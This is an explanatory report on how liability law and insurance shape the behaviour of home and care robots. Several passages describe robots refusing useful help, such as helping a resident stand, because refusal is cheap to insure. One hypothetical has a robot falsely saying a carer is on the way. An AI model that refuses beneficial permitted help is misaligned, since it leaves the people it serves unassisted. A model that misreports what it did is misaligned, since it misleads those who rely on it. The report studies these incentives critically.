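# Insurance underwriting and the safety behaviour of home and care robots

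## Home and care robots, and how insurance works

A general-purpose robot is a mobile machine with arms that can do many household or care tasks, such as emptying a dishwasher, carrying laundry or fetching a glass of water. Its software learned these skills from examples instead of following hand-written rules for each one, and a remote operator sometimes takes control. People may ask it to do a wider range of things than a robot vacuum cleaner or a factory arm, and it comes closer to them while it works. Because it is strong enough to carry a full laundry basket, it can also knock someone over.

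When that happens, somebody has to pay, and insurance is the usual way to arrange who does. Underwriting means deciding whether to insure a risk, at what price and on what conditions. An underwriter who covers a robot's maker, its owner or a care home also influences what they let the robot do. That influence could lead to robots that refuse useful tasks, because refusal is cheap to insure, or that take too many chances, because someone else pays for the accidents. The central question about insuring these robots is whether underwriting can instead lead them to accept a risk when the benefit justifies it.

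### What the robots can do in late 2026

NEO, a humanoid from the Norwegian-American company 1X, is a fair example of what a household can buy. It costs $20,000, or $499 a month on subscription, with a $200 deposit. Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, expected it in American homes towards the end of 2026. The robot is 5 feet 6 inches tall, has a soft body and moves slowly. According to Merritt (2025), in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*, it can carry about 55 pounds, runs for four hours on a charge, and sometimes falls over. Its hands have touch sensors and can control how hard they press, but Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, judged that the hardware still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores.

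Remote operation fills that gap. For a harder job, such as cleaning a bathroom, a 1X employee puts on a virtual-reality headset, sees through the robot's cameras and controls its body. These sessions also help train the software, so employees should have to do less of the work if the training succeeds.

It is hard to say how large that share is now. Merritt noted that when a Wall Street Journal reporter tried NEO in 2025, the robot did none of its tasks autonomously. Ian Stewart, a product-liability litigator writing in 2026 for CLM, a professional body for insurance claims and litigation, put NEO at 60–70% autonomy, with an operator in California supplying the rest, but gave no source for the figure. *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом*, published in the Russian magazine Computerra in October 2026, still described a robot that works under an operator's control.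 One difficulty is that a percentage of autonomy could refer to minutes, tasks or single movements. A robot might spend 70% of its minutes under its own control, walking and waiting, and hand every difficult grasp to a person. The choice of measure would matter a lot to an insurer, since accidents probably cluster in the difficult moments.

Other makers are at earlier stages or sell simpler products. CLM reports that the American company Figure AI placed its Figure 03 in homes for early testing in late 2025. The robot has foam-padded limbs and fingertip sensors that detect a force of three grams. Around the same time, the Chinese company Unitree began shipping the R1, an entry-level model priced at $4,900. Tesla has said that, for now, its Optimus programme is mainly about learning and collecting data.

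Care robots that handle people's bodies are further from the market. In early 2025, engineers at Waseda University in Tokyo showed their humanoid AIREC, which weighs roughly 150 kilograms, rolling a man from his back onto his side, as a carer does when changing a nappy or preventing bedsores. Shigeki Sugano, who leads the project, then expected care facilities to start using such machines around 2030. AIREC is heavier than a home robot such as NEO, whose 55-pound load is less than half of what most adults weigh. A robot of NEO's class could steady a person but could not lift one.

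### How many there are

Most published figures count humanoids, meaning robots of roughly human shape, wherever they work. Estimates for the first half of 2026 differ by more than a factor of two. The research firm Smart Analytics Global estimated worldwide shipments at about 19,100, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026). Counterpoint Research (2026) estimated more than 22,000. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) reported an estimate of nearly 25,000 from IDC, another research firm. Chinese industry bodies give higher numbers for Chinese robots alone. One alliance claimed over 30,000, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026), and the China Humanoid Robotics and Embodied Intelligence Committee of 100 claimed more than 40,000, according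 to Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026).

The lowest and highest figures cover the same parts of the world. Smart Analytics Global and the Committee of 100 both give Chinese makers about 97% of world shipments, so the dispute is over how many robots those makers shipped. Whether a counter means robots built, shipped or sold explains little of the gap. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao, 2026) gives Unitree's 2025 numbers from its listing prospectus: 5,716 humanoids built, 5,511 shipped and 5,215 booked as sales. These differ by less than 10%, far less than a doubling.

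The remaining question is how the Committee defined a humanoid, which the evidence cannot settle because, as Liao points out, its report did not disclose how it counted. Definitions can change the totals. The International Federation of Robotics, a trade body, requires a human-like appearance and autonomous operation in an environment designed for people, but not legs. It found about 7,000 sold in 2025, excluding consumer and military models, according to *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (Reuters, 2026). The research firm Omdia, cited by Fortune (2026), counted more than 13,000 shipped in the same year. A strict reading of the Federation's autonomy requirement would exclude a robot that an operator drives by headset.

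None of these totals shows how many robots work in private homes. Counterpoint Research comes closest, with a breakdown of shipments for the first half of 2026. Entertainment, performance, research and data production together took more than 60%, service and guidance about 19%, manufacturing 13% and warehousing 5%. That leaves less than 3% for everything else, which would be fewer than about 700 machines, although some small models sold for entertainment may well be in private homes. Counterpoint's newest count, reported on December 4 by Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026), passed 38,000 for the first nine months of the year. Counterpoint attributes the growth mainly to shops, amusement parks and public transport.

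In April, IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecast shipments of more than 510,000 humanoids in 2030, and by September IDC had raised its forecast to more than 750,000. Smart Analytics Global nevertheless expects no mass market for household humanoids within five years. TechRepublic reports that recent American rules generally keep new foreign-made models from getting the authorization they need for import or sale, which could particularly slow the spread of cheap Chinese robots in American homes. An insurer entering this market in 2026 would therefore find a small but unknown number of home robots, partly operated by people.

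### How a liability policy works

Suppose a household owns such a robot and buys liability insurance, which covers what policyholders legally owe to people they have harmed. In this example, whose figures are invented, the household pays a premium of $300 a year. The insurer promises to pay for injuries the robot causes to others, up to a limit of $300,000 per accident. The household pays the first $1,000, called the deductible.

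One evening the robot carries a pan of soup to the table and spills it over a visiting neighbour, who needs hospital treatment and misses a month of work. The neighbour demands $60,000. In this example, the law holds the household responsible. The household reports the accident and makes a claim, which is a request for payment under the policy. The insurer's investigator collects the medical bills and the robot's recording of the spill, and checks that the policy covers this kind of loss. If it does, the insurer pays the neighbour $59,000 and the household pays $1,000. If a court had awarded $400,000 instead, the household would have owed roughly $100,000 because of the policy's limit.

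The wording of the policy could change all this. An exclusion removes a kind of loss from cover. If the policy excluded burns from hot food, the insurer would owe nothing, and the household would still owe the neighbour the full amount. A condition is something the policyholder must do, or keep the robot from doing, for cover to apply, such as installing safety updates within two weeks or keeping the robot away from the stove. A household that ignored a condition might lose its cover for an accident that the insurer would otherwise have paid for. How strictly courts enforce such terms varies from place to place.

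First-party cover pays the insured person for their own loss, whoever was at fault. If the robot had scalded its owner, the owner's liability insurance would normally not have paid, because people cannot owe damages to themselves, but health or accident insurance might have. This distinction is important in care because the person nearest the robot is usually the person it serves.

The insurer can afford to promise $300,000 of cover for a $300 premium because it collects from many households and expects few of them to have a serious accident in any year. This doesn't work if many accidents happen at once, which they might with robots, because one faulty software update can reach every machine of a model overnight. Insurers therefore buy their own insurance, called reinsurance. In one common form, the household's insurer gives a reinsurer part of the premium, and the reinsurer pays the part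 of any claim above, say, $100,000. A reinsurer that doesn't want to cover home robots can therefore make them hard to insure, even though it never deals with households.

### How insurance changes care, and what insurers do about it

Two problems come with almost every kind of insurance. One is moral hazard, which means that people may take less care when someone else pays for the loss. A household with full cover may let the robot carry soup through a room full of guests, while an uninsured household would carry the pan by hand. A maker with generous cover may test a new grasping skill for a week instead of a month. Deductibles exist partly to counter this, by making the policyholder pay part of the loss.

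Adverse selection occurs when high-risk customers are more likely than low-risk ones to buy insurance. Suppose half of all robot owners live alone in uncluttered flats and cost an insurer an average of $100 a year in claims, while the other half have toddlers and steep stairs and cost $500. An insurer that cannot tell the two groups apart must charge everyone at least $300. Many low-risk owners will find that poor value and go without, which leaves the insurer with the costly households and forces the price towards $500. Insurers ask so many questions before selling a policy largely to prevent this.

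Insurers have several tools against both problems. An insurer can refuse the risk or charge more for it, for example $500 for a household with toddlers and $100 for a quiet flat. It can exclude the worst hazards, or cover them on condition that the owner takes precautions. It can inspect the home or the maker's test records before it agrees to provide cover. After an accident it can investigate, and decline to pay if the policyholder broke a condition or misdescribed the home. The few insurers that already sell policies written for robots have these same tools.

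Robots do not pay premiums or deductibles, so insurance can change their behaviour only through people: the engineers who train and update the software, the owner who permits or forbids tasks, the care home that writes instructions for staff, and the remote operator who follows company rules. For example, if insurers charge more to cover robots that help people out of chairs, the robots' behaviour changes when a manager at the maker responds to the higher premium by having the skill improved or, more quickly, switched off.

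### Helping someone to stand

For example, an elderly resident who is unsteady on her feet may ask the robot to help her up from an armchair so she can go to the bathroom. The robot can offer an arm and take some of her weight, or it can decline.

If the robot helps her, she may still fall. The robot may misjudge her balance, grip her too hard, move too late, or fall on her. An injury of that sort is harm by action, meaning that something the robot did caused it.

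Declining to help can also lead to injury. She may get up on her own, as she has done for years, and fall with nobody beside her. Or she may stay in the chair and, over months, lose the strength she needs to stand at all. If the robot could have prevented these injuries by helping, they are harm by omission. A broken hip is the same injury to the resident whether the robot helped or declined, but the two cases look very different to an investigator. If she falls with the robot's hand on her arm, the investigator has a recording, a machine to examine and a company to question, whereas a fall ten minutes after a refusal looks like an ordinary fall at home, and quite possibly nobody connects it with the robot.

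Over-caution means refusing or restricting a task that would lower total expected harm or bring a benefit worth the risk. A robot that declines every request for help to stand is over-cautious if its help would prevent more injury overall than it caused. Declining and calling a carer is still the better choice when the resident is too heavy for the robot's arm, or when a trained carer is in the next room and can come at once. The robot also has options between helping and refusing, such as bringing the resident's walking frame or standing close by while she gets up on her own, though each of these carries some risk too.

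Calibrated risk-taking means acting when the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm, counting harm from not acting as well as harm from acting. A calibrated robot would help this resident on some mornings and decline on others, depending on how steady she was, how good its grip and balance were, and who else was near. She would sometimes fall while it was holding her. An insurer that judged the robot only by those falls would rate it worse than one that never offered an arm, even if the calibrated robot's residents broke fewer hips.

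## Establishing who is liable when a robot causes injury

Before pricing liability cover, an underwriter has to know who would lose a lawsuit. Suppose a robot is helping an 84-year-old care home resident with thin bones out of an armchair. It grips her forearm too hard and breaks a bone. She could sue the robot's maker, the company that supplied its AI model, the technician who set it up, the care home, or the company whose employee was steering the robot by headset. Which of them owes her money depends on why the robot gripped too hard and on where she lives.

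Courts have had little chance to rule on injuries caused by home robots. Ian Stewart, writing for CLM, expects the first lawsuit over a serious injury to resemble the early cases about Tesla's Autopilot, with disputes over the company's data and whether the user failed to supervise the robot. For now, underwriters have to reason from general rules of liability.

### What counts as a defect in the United States

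Products liability in the United States is mostly state law. Courts often follow the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of the law published in 1998 by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges and lawyers. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) quotes the rule that the defect must exist "at the time of sale or distribution". The defect can be in the manufacture, the design, or the instructions and warnings.

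The Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* defines a manufacturing defect as a production mistake that leaves a product short of the maker's own design specifications. If a worker glued a force sensor badly, and the robot's hand therefore pressed harder than it was designed to, the injured resident has a simple case, because the maker is liable however careful it was in production.

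Learned behaviour is hard to classify as a manufacturing defect. Robots of one model usually run the same software, so a bad grasping habit is present in all of them and is part of the design. An injured resident might have a stronger claim if the maker had specified a limit, say 60 newtons on a person's arm, and the recording showed 110. She could argue that the robot departed from its specification, but the maker would answer that the factory built exactly what the engineers planned.

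American courts use two tests for design defects. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. The resident would probably win on this test, since few people expect a care robot to break an arm. But *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* (Clune, 2024) reports that about half of the states have dropped or restricted it. *Arriving at Reasonable Alternative Design*, by Henderson and Twerski, who drafted the Restatement's rules, argues that the test cannot work on its own except where a product malfunctions. A grip far stronger than the task needed looks like a malfunction, but one that tightened because the resident was slipping does not, and ordinary people have no settled idea yet of how gently a robot should catch someone.

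Most courts now prefer the risk-utility test. The resident must show that the maker could reasonably have used a safer design that was practical and affordable. Nobody needs to have sold that design. According to FindLaw's *U.S. Product Liability Law Undergoes Revisions*, expert testimony that the maker could have adopted it at the time is enough.

*Operational Agency* (2026) links the test to a formula that Judge Learned Hand gave in a 1947 case about a barge. A party is careless if B < PL, where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. Suppose a device that limits grip force costs $30 per robot, and without it the robot has a 1 in 500 chance of causing a $25,000 injury during its life. PL is then $50, more than the $30 burden, so the maker should have fitted the device. This calculation assumes that the limiter does no harm of its own, such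 as letting people slip.

Stewart thinks failure to warn may be the easiest claim to bring. He would have makers tell buyers when a robot might topple or grip too hard, and that it may fail to tell a child from an adult. A manual that forbids use on people with brittle bones would help the maker only somewhat in the resident's case, because a warning does not normally excuse a danger that a reasonable design would have removed, and she is unlikely to have read the manual herself.

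All three kinds of claim depend on the robot's condition "at the time of sale", which makes them harder to apply when the robot changes afterwards. Stewart asks what "design" a plaintiff is challenging once learning has altered the robot's decisions. Software updates are easier to deal with because each has a date and a version number. A court could treat sending an update as a new distribution, or judge it under ordinary negligence. It is harder to assess a robot that adapts by itself in one building, for instance by holding a resident more firmly after she slipped twice. If this injured her, her lawyer would probably challenge the original decision to sell a robot that could learn to grip that hard with no fixed limit, since that decision was part of the design at the time of sale. Many states also require makers to warn about serious dangers that they discover after the sale.

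American courts disagree on whether software by itself is a product. Lanphear (2025) describes a majority rule that electronic data is not a product for the purposes of strict liability, which is liability without proof of carelessness. But the UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* recounts that in Garcia v. Character.AI, a court let a product claim over a chatbot app go ahead. The AI LEAD Act, a bill from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would make AI systems products nationwide. A company that supplied only a robot's AI model could gain a lot from a ruling that software is not a product, but the robot's maker would gain little, because a robot with software in it is plainly a product.

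### What Directive 2024/2853 changes in Europe

European legislators answered several of these questions in advance in *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which replaces a 1985 law. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026; a correction in May moved this date one day earlier. Robots sold before then stay under the old rules, so two identical machines in one care home could fall under different laws.

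The Directive defines software as a product. It also treats a digital service as a component if the product needs that service to perform one of its functions. The resident need not prove that anyone was careless, but she must still prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. To decide this, a court considers foreseeable use, the needs of the product's intended users, and the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. A maker of robots for elderly care must therefore account for how easily elderly people's arms can be injured.

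Explanatory paragraphs called recitals precede the articles and help courts interpret them. One recital in the law's final draft, the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), covers products that learn. It states that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The resident's lawyer would therefore not have to prove that the robot already behaved dangerously when it left the factory.

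The other large change concerns the maker's control of a product, which lasts as long as the maker can supply updates, itself or through another company. During that time, the maker cannot escape liability by proving that a defect arose after sale if the cause was its software, an update, or the lack of an update needed for safety. For example, if a robot's grip was gentle in January and an update in March made it stronger, the maker is liable for the March version. If the maker issued a repair that the care home never installed, the maker would not be liable for the missing update, but it might still be liable for the original fault.

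The manufacturer can also defend itself by proving that no one could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced knowledge available while it controlled the product. This defence weakens over time for a fleet of connected robots, because each injury adds to what the manufacturer could have known.

Without rules on disclosure and presumed defects, most claims about learned software would fail for lack of proof. Once the resident presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose what it has, such as the force recording, the software version and the test results. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets, but the court may require the maker to present the material in an understandable form. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the robot was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the robot did not meet mandatory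 safety rules meant to prevent this kind of injury, including a legal requirement to keep logs, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

Even with full disclosure, nobody may be able to explain why a robot's neural network produced a particular grip. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume one once the claimant shows that a defect is likely. She does not have to explain how the AI works. The maker can rebut any such presumption, for example with data showing that the robot's hand stayed within safe limits and that the claimant had fallen against a table.

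The maker cannot contract out of its liability to the injured person. If the maker is outside the Union, as most makers of humanoids are, the injured person can also claim from its importer or authorised representative, or, if neither exists in the Union, from the company that handled warehousing and dispatch. The right to claim generally expires ten years after the robot reached the market. A substantial modification starts a new period, and under the recitals an update or continuous learning can count as a substantial modification. A major upgrade might therefore bring an older robot under the new rules.

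### How far the new rules have reached

The Directive binds governments, which must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. In September, Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026) found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so. Twelve other states had drafts, seven had taken early steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that the German parliament passed its act in October and that the act takes effect on 9 December. If a government is late, the resident generally cannot rely on the Directive itself against a private company. She would have to use existing national law, which courts interpret in line with the Directive as far as they can.

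National versions will also differ a little. Finland does not allow the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect. The Finnish and Swedish drafts also leave out the word "excessive", so a claimant would need to show only difficulties of proof. Lanphear and colleagues doubt that the Directive permits this, and expect claimants to look for the most favourable country to sue in.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have made claims based on fault easier to prove, such as a claim that a care home used an AI system carelessly. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so claims against anyone other than the businesses in the product's supply chain still depend on each country's rules.

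Great Britain still applies the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which follows the European law of 1985. A maker can still avoid liability by showing that the defect did not exist when it supplied the product, and it is unclear whether software supplied separately counts as a product. The Law Commission, which advises on reform in England and Wales, began reviewing the Act in 2025. Northern Ireland has to adopt the new Directive, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*, so the same robot could be subject to different rules in Belfast and Liverpool.

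### The other defendants

If a remote operator closed the hand, the maker may be liable for the operator's mistake as well as for its product, because employers are generally liable for their employees' carelessness at work. The resident would have to show that the operator was careless, which might be hard if the video lagged by half a second at the time. But that lag is arguably a defect in the robot. The Directive excludes services as such but covers digital services that a product needs to function, and remote operation falls somewhere between the two. A court might treat the link and the controls as part of the robot and the operator's judgement as ordinary negligence. The robot's log has to record who was in control when the hand closed.

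The care home owes its residents reasonable care. It would be liable if a manager sent the robot to a resident whose care plan forbade anyone to pull on her arms, or if staff had already reported bruises and the home kept using the robot. The home is also automatically liable when an employee, such as a nurse, carelessly injures a resident. Under present rules a robot is not an employee, so the home is not automatically liable for the robot's mistakes.

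In a private house, the owner takes the care home's place but has a lighter duty. A son who bought the robot for his mother would generally be liable only if he had been careless, for instance by letting it lift her against the instructions in the manual. Stewart mentions the owner who gives an ambiguous command. "Help her up, quickly" could be one, but a jury might well think a robot for elderly people should be able to handle it.

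A model supplier's liability depends heavily on the country. In Europe, the supplier counts as a component manufacturer, and if its model made the robot defective, the resident can claim the full amount from either the supplier or the robot maker. In the United States, according to the law firm McCarter & English, a company that modifies an AI model can expose itself to liability and give the original supplier a defence. For example, the supplier could argue this defence if a robot maker trained a purchased model further on its own recordings of grasping.

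An installer who set the resident's weight wrongly would face an ordinary negligence claim. One who replaced the robot's hand with a stronger model could be in a worse position, because the Directive treats a business as a product's manufacturer if it substantially modifies the product outside the original maker's control and then puts it into service. Simple repairs do not make a business the manufacturer.

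Several of these parties may have contributed to the same fracture. Suppose the resident's damages are $65,000, and a jury blames the maker for 70% and the care home for 30%. In an American state where each defendant pays only its own share, the maker owes $45,500 and the home $19,500, and the resident bears the loss if either is insolvent. Under the European Directive, the maker owes her the full amount despite the home's mistake, and may then try to recover part of it from the home under national law. An underwriter covering a maker in Europe therefore has to consider how carelessly the maker's customers might use the robot. The AI LEAD Act would also direct claims to the developer first. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), a business that only uses an AI system could be liable for misuse or unauthorized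 changes, but could ask the court to dismiss it if the developer was available and solvent.

### When failing to help creates liability

Now suppose the robot declines to help, and she falls on her way to the bathroom. English and American law impose no general duty to rescue a stranger, even when rescue would be easy. Germany and France punish people who ignore someone in serious danger, but those laws apply to people who could have helped, not to robots. To recover money for the fall, she needs a more specific reason why somebody owed her help.

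Her best claim is against the care home, which accepted responsibility for her when she moved in. American federal rules require nursing homes in the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid to provide adequate supervision and assistance devices to prevent accidents. If her care plan called for help with standing, the home had to provide it, whether by robot or by nurse, and the robot's refusal does not excuse the home. The home would have a better defence if the robot had called a carer who came promptly, but she had stood up before the carer arrived.

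A second route to liability is an undertaking, meaning that someone began to help or promised to. Under American law, a person who takes on a task needed for someone else's safety can be liable for doing it carelessly if this increases the danger or if the other person relied on the help. Courts would have to decide how this applies to the company behind a robot. Suppose a robot lifts a woman halfway and lets go, or tells her that a carer is on the way when it has not called one. In both cases she is worse off than if the robot had ignored her. A lawyer who wanted to avoid such claims might well advise the maker to have the robot refuse to help from the start.

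The maker's advertising can also create liability. If it promised that the robot would prevent falls, an American buyer could sue for breach of warranty or misrepresentation. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, when a product's very purpose is to prevent damage, a court considers whether it failed to do so. The directive's recitals give a smoke alarm as an example. A robot sold specifically to stop falls might count as such a product, but one sold to fold laundry, carry plates and keep people company probably would not.

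There is usually no claim when a robot fails to prevent an injury, unless someone had a duty to prevent it. A laundry robot that stands by while a visitor chokes has not legally harmed the visitor, unless its maker or owner had promised that it would do more. Product law mostly leads to the same result. The Restatement, as quoted in FindLaw's *The 3rd Restatement of Torts*, ties a design defect to the "foreseeable risks of harm posed by the product". The risk that an unsteady woman falls while walking alone comes from her condition, not from the robot. The European recitals similarly separate safety from fitness for use, so a robot that refuses every request may be useless without being unsafe.

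This line between action and omission is not always clear. A car without seat belts can be defective even though the crash causes the injury, because protecting people in a crash is part of making a safe car. By the same reasoning, a robot that is already holding a resident and fails to tighten its grip when she slips could be defective. The case for liability weakens the less the robot was involved. The resident would also have to prove that the robot's help would have prevented her fall.

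### Defending a bolder design by the injuries it prevents

A robot that helps people to stand will injure some of them. Under the risk-utility test, its maker can sometimes answer an injured resident's claim by showing that the robot prevents more injuries than it causes. The Restatement's commentary requires a court to consider the overall safety of a proposed alternative design, so a design that would have spared the plaintiff is not enough if it would have brought equal or greater dangers of another kind.

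The figures below are invented. They cover 1,000 residents over one year. The average cost is $8,000 for a grip injury, since most are bruises, and $50,000 for a fall.

| Design | Grip injuries | Injuries from falls | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses to help with standing | 0 | 60 | $3,000,000 |
| Helps with a firm grip | 10 | 30 | $1,580,000 |
| Helps with a lighter grip | 4 | 32 | $1,632,000 |
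| Helps by holding a belt around the waist | 2 | 30 | $1,546,000, including $30,000 for belts |

If the resident argued that the robot should have refused, the maker would have a strong answer, because refusal prevents ten grip injuries but adds thirty falls. The maker could also defend using the firm grip instead of the lighter one, because the lighter grip avoids $48,000 in grip injuries but adds $100,000 in falls. In Hand's terms, the burden of that precaution exceeds the harm it avoids.

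Her lawyer would make a better comparison, with a robot that steadies people using a belt, as human carers already do. Using belts would cost $30,000 and prevent eight grip injuries worth $64,000, with no more falls. The firm-grip robot fails the risk-utility test against that design, although it is far safer than no robot. Risk-utility analysis can therefore justify a maker's decision to offer help, but not a needlessly rough way of helping.

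Even a sound defence based on the robot's benefits may fail. It does not apply to a manufacturing defect such as the badly glued sensor, because the court does not weigh risks against benefits in those cases. In a state that uses the consumer expectations test, a jury may never make that comparison. The maker also needs good evidence that the robot prevented falls, ideally from similar residents with and without it, whereas the resident can prove her injury with an X-ray. In Europe, the Directive lists circumstances for the court to consider but gives no rule for weighing a product's benefits. England's High Court accepted in 2016, in a case about a broken hip implant, that risks and benefits can affect the level of safety people are entitled to expect, but courts elsewhere need not follow it.

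The maker of the refusing robot would seldom need these arguments. Although its design has the highest total cost in the table, the maker would probably owe nothing for the 60 injuries unless it had promised to prevent falls. The maker of the helping robot might win most of the lawsuits against it but would still have to pay lawyers.

### Why an injury to an old person can cost little

The amount a defendant owes also depends on who was hurt. Courts usually award medical costs, lost earnings, the cost of extra care and, where the law allows, money for pain and suffering. Suppose the robot also breaks the forearm of a visiting 45-year-old builder. He and the resident each need treatment costing $25,000, and a jury awards each of them $40,000 for pain. The builder earns $45,000 a year and cannot work for two years, so his claim comes to $155,000, compared with $65,000 for hers.

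Permanent injuries widen the gap in compensation, because an 84-year-old has fewer years of care and pain ahead of her. The gap can be wider still for a death, because many fatal accident laws mainly compensate dependants for the money the dead person would have provided. The builder's children might receive $30,000 a year until they grow up, whereas a retired widow with adult children has no dependants. English law adds a fixed sum for bereavement, but adult children cannot claim it. The European Directive requires compensation for material losses such as medical bills and lost income, and leaves pain and suffering to national law.

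The cost of suing also matters. According to Stewart, a lawyer in a robot case would need decision logs, sensor data, the exact version of the model, and experts who can interpret them. If that costs $100,000, a lawyer who works for a share of the award will not take a claim worth $65,000. European rules on disclosure and presumptions should lower this cost. California allows courts to award lawyers' fees when a care provider recklessly neglects an elderly person, partly so that lawyers will accept such cases. American juries can also add punitive damages, which do not depend on the victim's earnings, so a care home that ignored repeated warnings could still face a very large verdict.

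In an ordinary case, with no recklessness or lost wages, an insurer may pay little or never receive a claim. A broken hip that leaves a resident permanently unable to walk can therefore cost the insurer less than a fracture that keeps a builder off work for two years.

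## Finding which insurance policy pays

After a robot injures someone, the insurance adjuster investigating the claim has to find a policy that covers the loss. Few owners have bought one written for robots, so the search usually starts with ordinary insurance. A court may order a care home or a son to pay for a broken arm, and the defendant may then discover that none of their policies covers it.

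### Household liability

Most American homeowners' policies follow a form drafted by the Insurance Services Office (ISO). The form's liability section covers injuries to other people and damage to their property. The 2011 edition of the standard form, HO 00 03, doesn't mention robots, so it would normally cover a household whose robot scalds a visiting neighbour.

A robot on wheels might fall under the form's exclusion for motor vehicles, which it defines as self-propelled land or amphibious vehicles. But the form makes exceptions for vehicles used only to service a residence and for those designed to assist disabled people, so the exclusion would probably not block most claims. A household that regularly rents its robot to the neighbours is more likely to lose coverage, because the form excludes most injuries connected with a business.

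The largest gap concerns injuries within the household. Liability cover excludes bodily injury "to you or an 'insured'", and the insured include relatives who live with the policyholder. Suppose a son buys a robot for his 84-year-old mother and carelessly lets it lift her against the manual's instructions, and it breaks her arm. His insurer would pay if she lives in her own flat, but not if she lives with him. In that case she could still sue the maker, but if the maker paid her and then sued the son for a share, he would have to pay it himself, because the form excludes that claim too.

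Insurers exclude these claims mainly because relatives who live together share money and interests. The son has little reason to dispute his mother's claim and may exaggerate his own fault so that she is paid. Family members also injure each other by accident fairly often, and insurers expect health insurance to cover those injuries. British household policies commonly have a similar exclusion.

The standard form can cover the household's liability to a paid carer who comes every morning, unless workers' compensation law entitles her to benefits.

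Injuries to the people who spend the most time within reach of the robot's arms cost the household's liability insurer almost nothing. The insurer has reason to worry about a robot that carries soup past guests, but little reason to discourage one from helping a grandmother out of her chair, or to check that it does so gently. If she is injured, her health insurer might recover its costs from the robot's maker, which would move the claim to the maker's policy.

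### The maker's general and products liability

A business usually buys commercial general liability insurance, which covers injuries it causes to outsiders and damage to their property. Products liability cover is either part of that policy or a separate one, and it would be the main source of compensation if a robot broke a customer's arm because of its design.

The policy pays only for an "occurrence". Law360's *How CGL Policies May Respond To Novel AI Psychosis Claims* gives the usual definition, an accident causing harm "neither expected nor intended from the standpoint of the insured". If the maker of a robot that helps people stand defends its design in court by comparing the injuries the robot causes with the falls it prevents, its insurer could argue that the maker expected those injuries. Most courts would probably reject that argument, because knowing that a product will hurt somebody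 is different from expecting a particular injury. The insurer would have a better argument if the maker had learned that an update was making the robot crush people's arms and left it running.

Even when the policy covers an accident, it generally does not cover the cost of recalling a fleet, repairing the robot itself or compensating a customer for purely financial loss. PYMNTS's *Insurers Face a New Risk From Autonomous Robots* notes that a standard business policy is likely to cover only the physical damage from a robot's failure, not the lost production that follows.

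Remote operation creates another gap. If an employee controlling the robot through a headset closed its hand too hard and injured someone, the maker's insurer might call this a mistake in a professional service and cite an exclusion for such services. The maker may also have professional liability insurance, often called errors and omissions cover, but those policies commonly exclude bodily injury. Andrew Hill of the broker WTW, quoted in Insurance Business' *Insurance wordings weren't built for robots that think for themselves*, expects autonomous robots to involve several kinds of policy, and advises brokers to start by checking what triggers each one and what it excludes.

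Product liability insurance may not cover a company that supplied only the AI model. According to PYMNTS, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re found that this insurance may pay only in places where the law treats AI software as a product.

### The care home's general and professional liability

A care home needs both general and professional liability insurance. If a robot knocks over a visitor in the corridor, the claim falls under general liability. If it breaks a resident's arm while helping her to stand, the claim probably falls under professional liability, which covers mistakes in the home's care. General liability policies for care providers often exclude health care services, so the two insurers may each argue that the other should pay. A home can avoid this dispute by buying both policies from one company.

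Unlike most policies, the professional policy normally covers omissions as well as acts. If a resident's care plan required help with standing, and she fell after the robot refused to help, her claim would go to the same insurer as a claim for an injury from the robot's grip. That insurer therefore has a financial reason to check whether refusals are causing falls. But it would see only part of the harm, because many residents who fall never make a claim.

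Timing can also leave the home uncovered. Many professional policies cover claims made during the policy year, whenever the injury happened. Suppose the robot hurts a resident in November, the insurer adds an AI exclusion when the policy renews in January, and her family sues in March. The January policy applies, so the home may have no cover unless it reported the accident to the insurer before the renewal.

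### Workers' compensation

If a care robot crushes a nurse's fingers, workers' compensation pays her medical costs and part of her lost wages, regardless of who was at fault. In exchange, American law usually prevents her from suing her employer. The law sets these benefits, so the insurer cannot refuse to pay on the grounds that a learned model controlled the robot's hand. The nurse can still sue the robot's maker, and the compensation insurer can generally reclaim its payments from any damages she receives. Britain instead requires employers to buy liability insurance, which normally pays only if the injured worker shows that the employer was at fault.

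Workers' compensation does not cover residents or visitors, and usually not a self-employed carer. But it gives the insurer that provides it a reason to want a robot that lifts, because nurses and carers often hurt their backs moving people. If the robot refuses to help and a nurse hurts her back lifting a resident alone, the injury becomes a claim on the home's workers' compensation policy. An insurer that covered both the staff and the residents could weigh the injuries a lifting robot causes against the back injuries it prevents.

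### Cyber insurance

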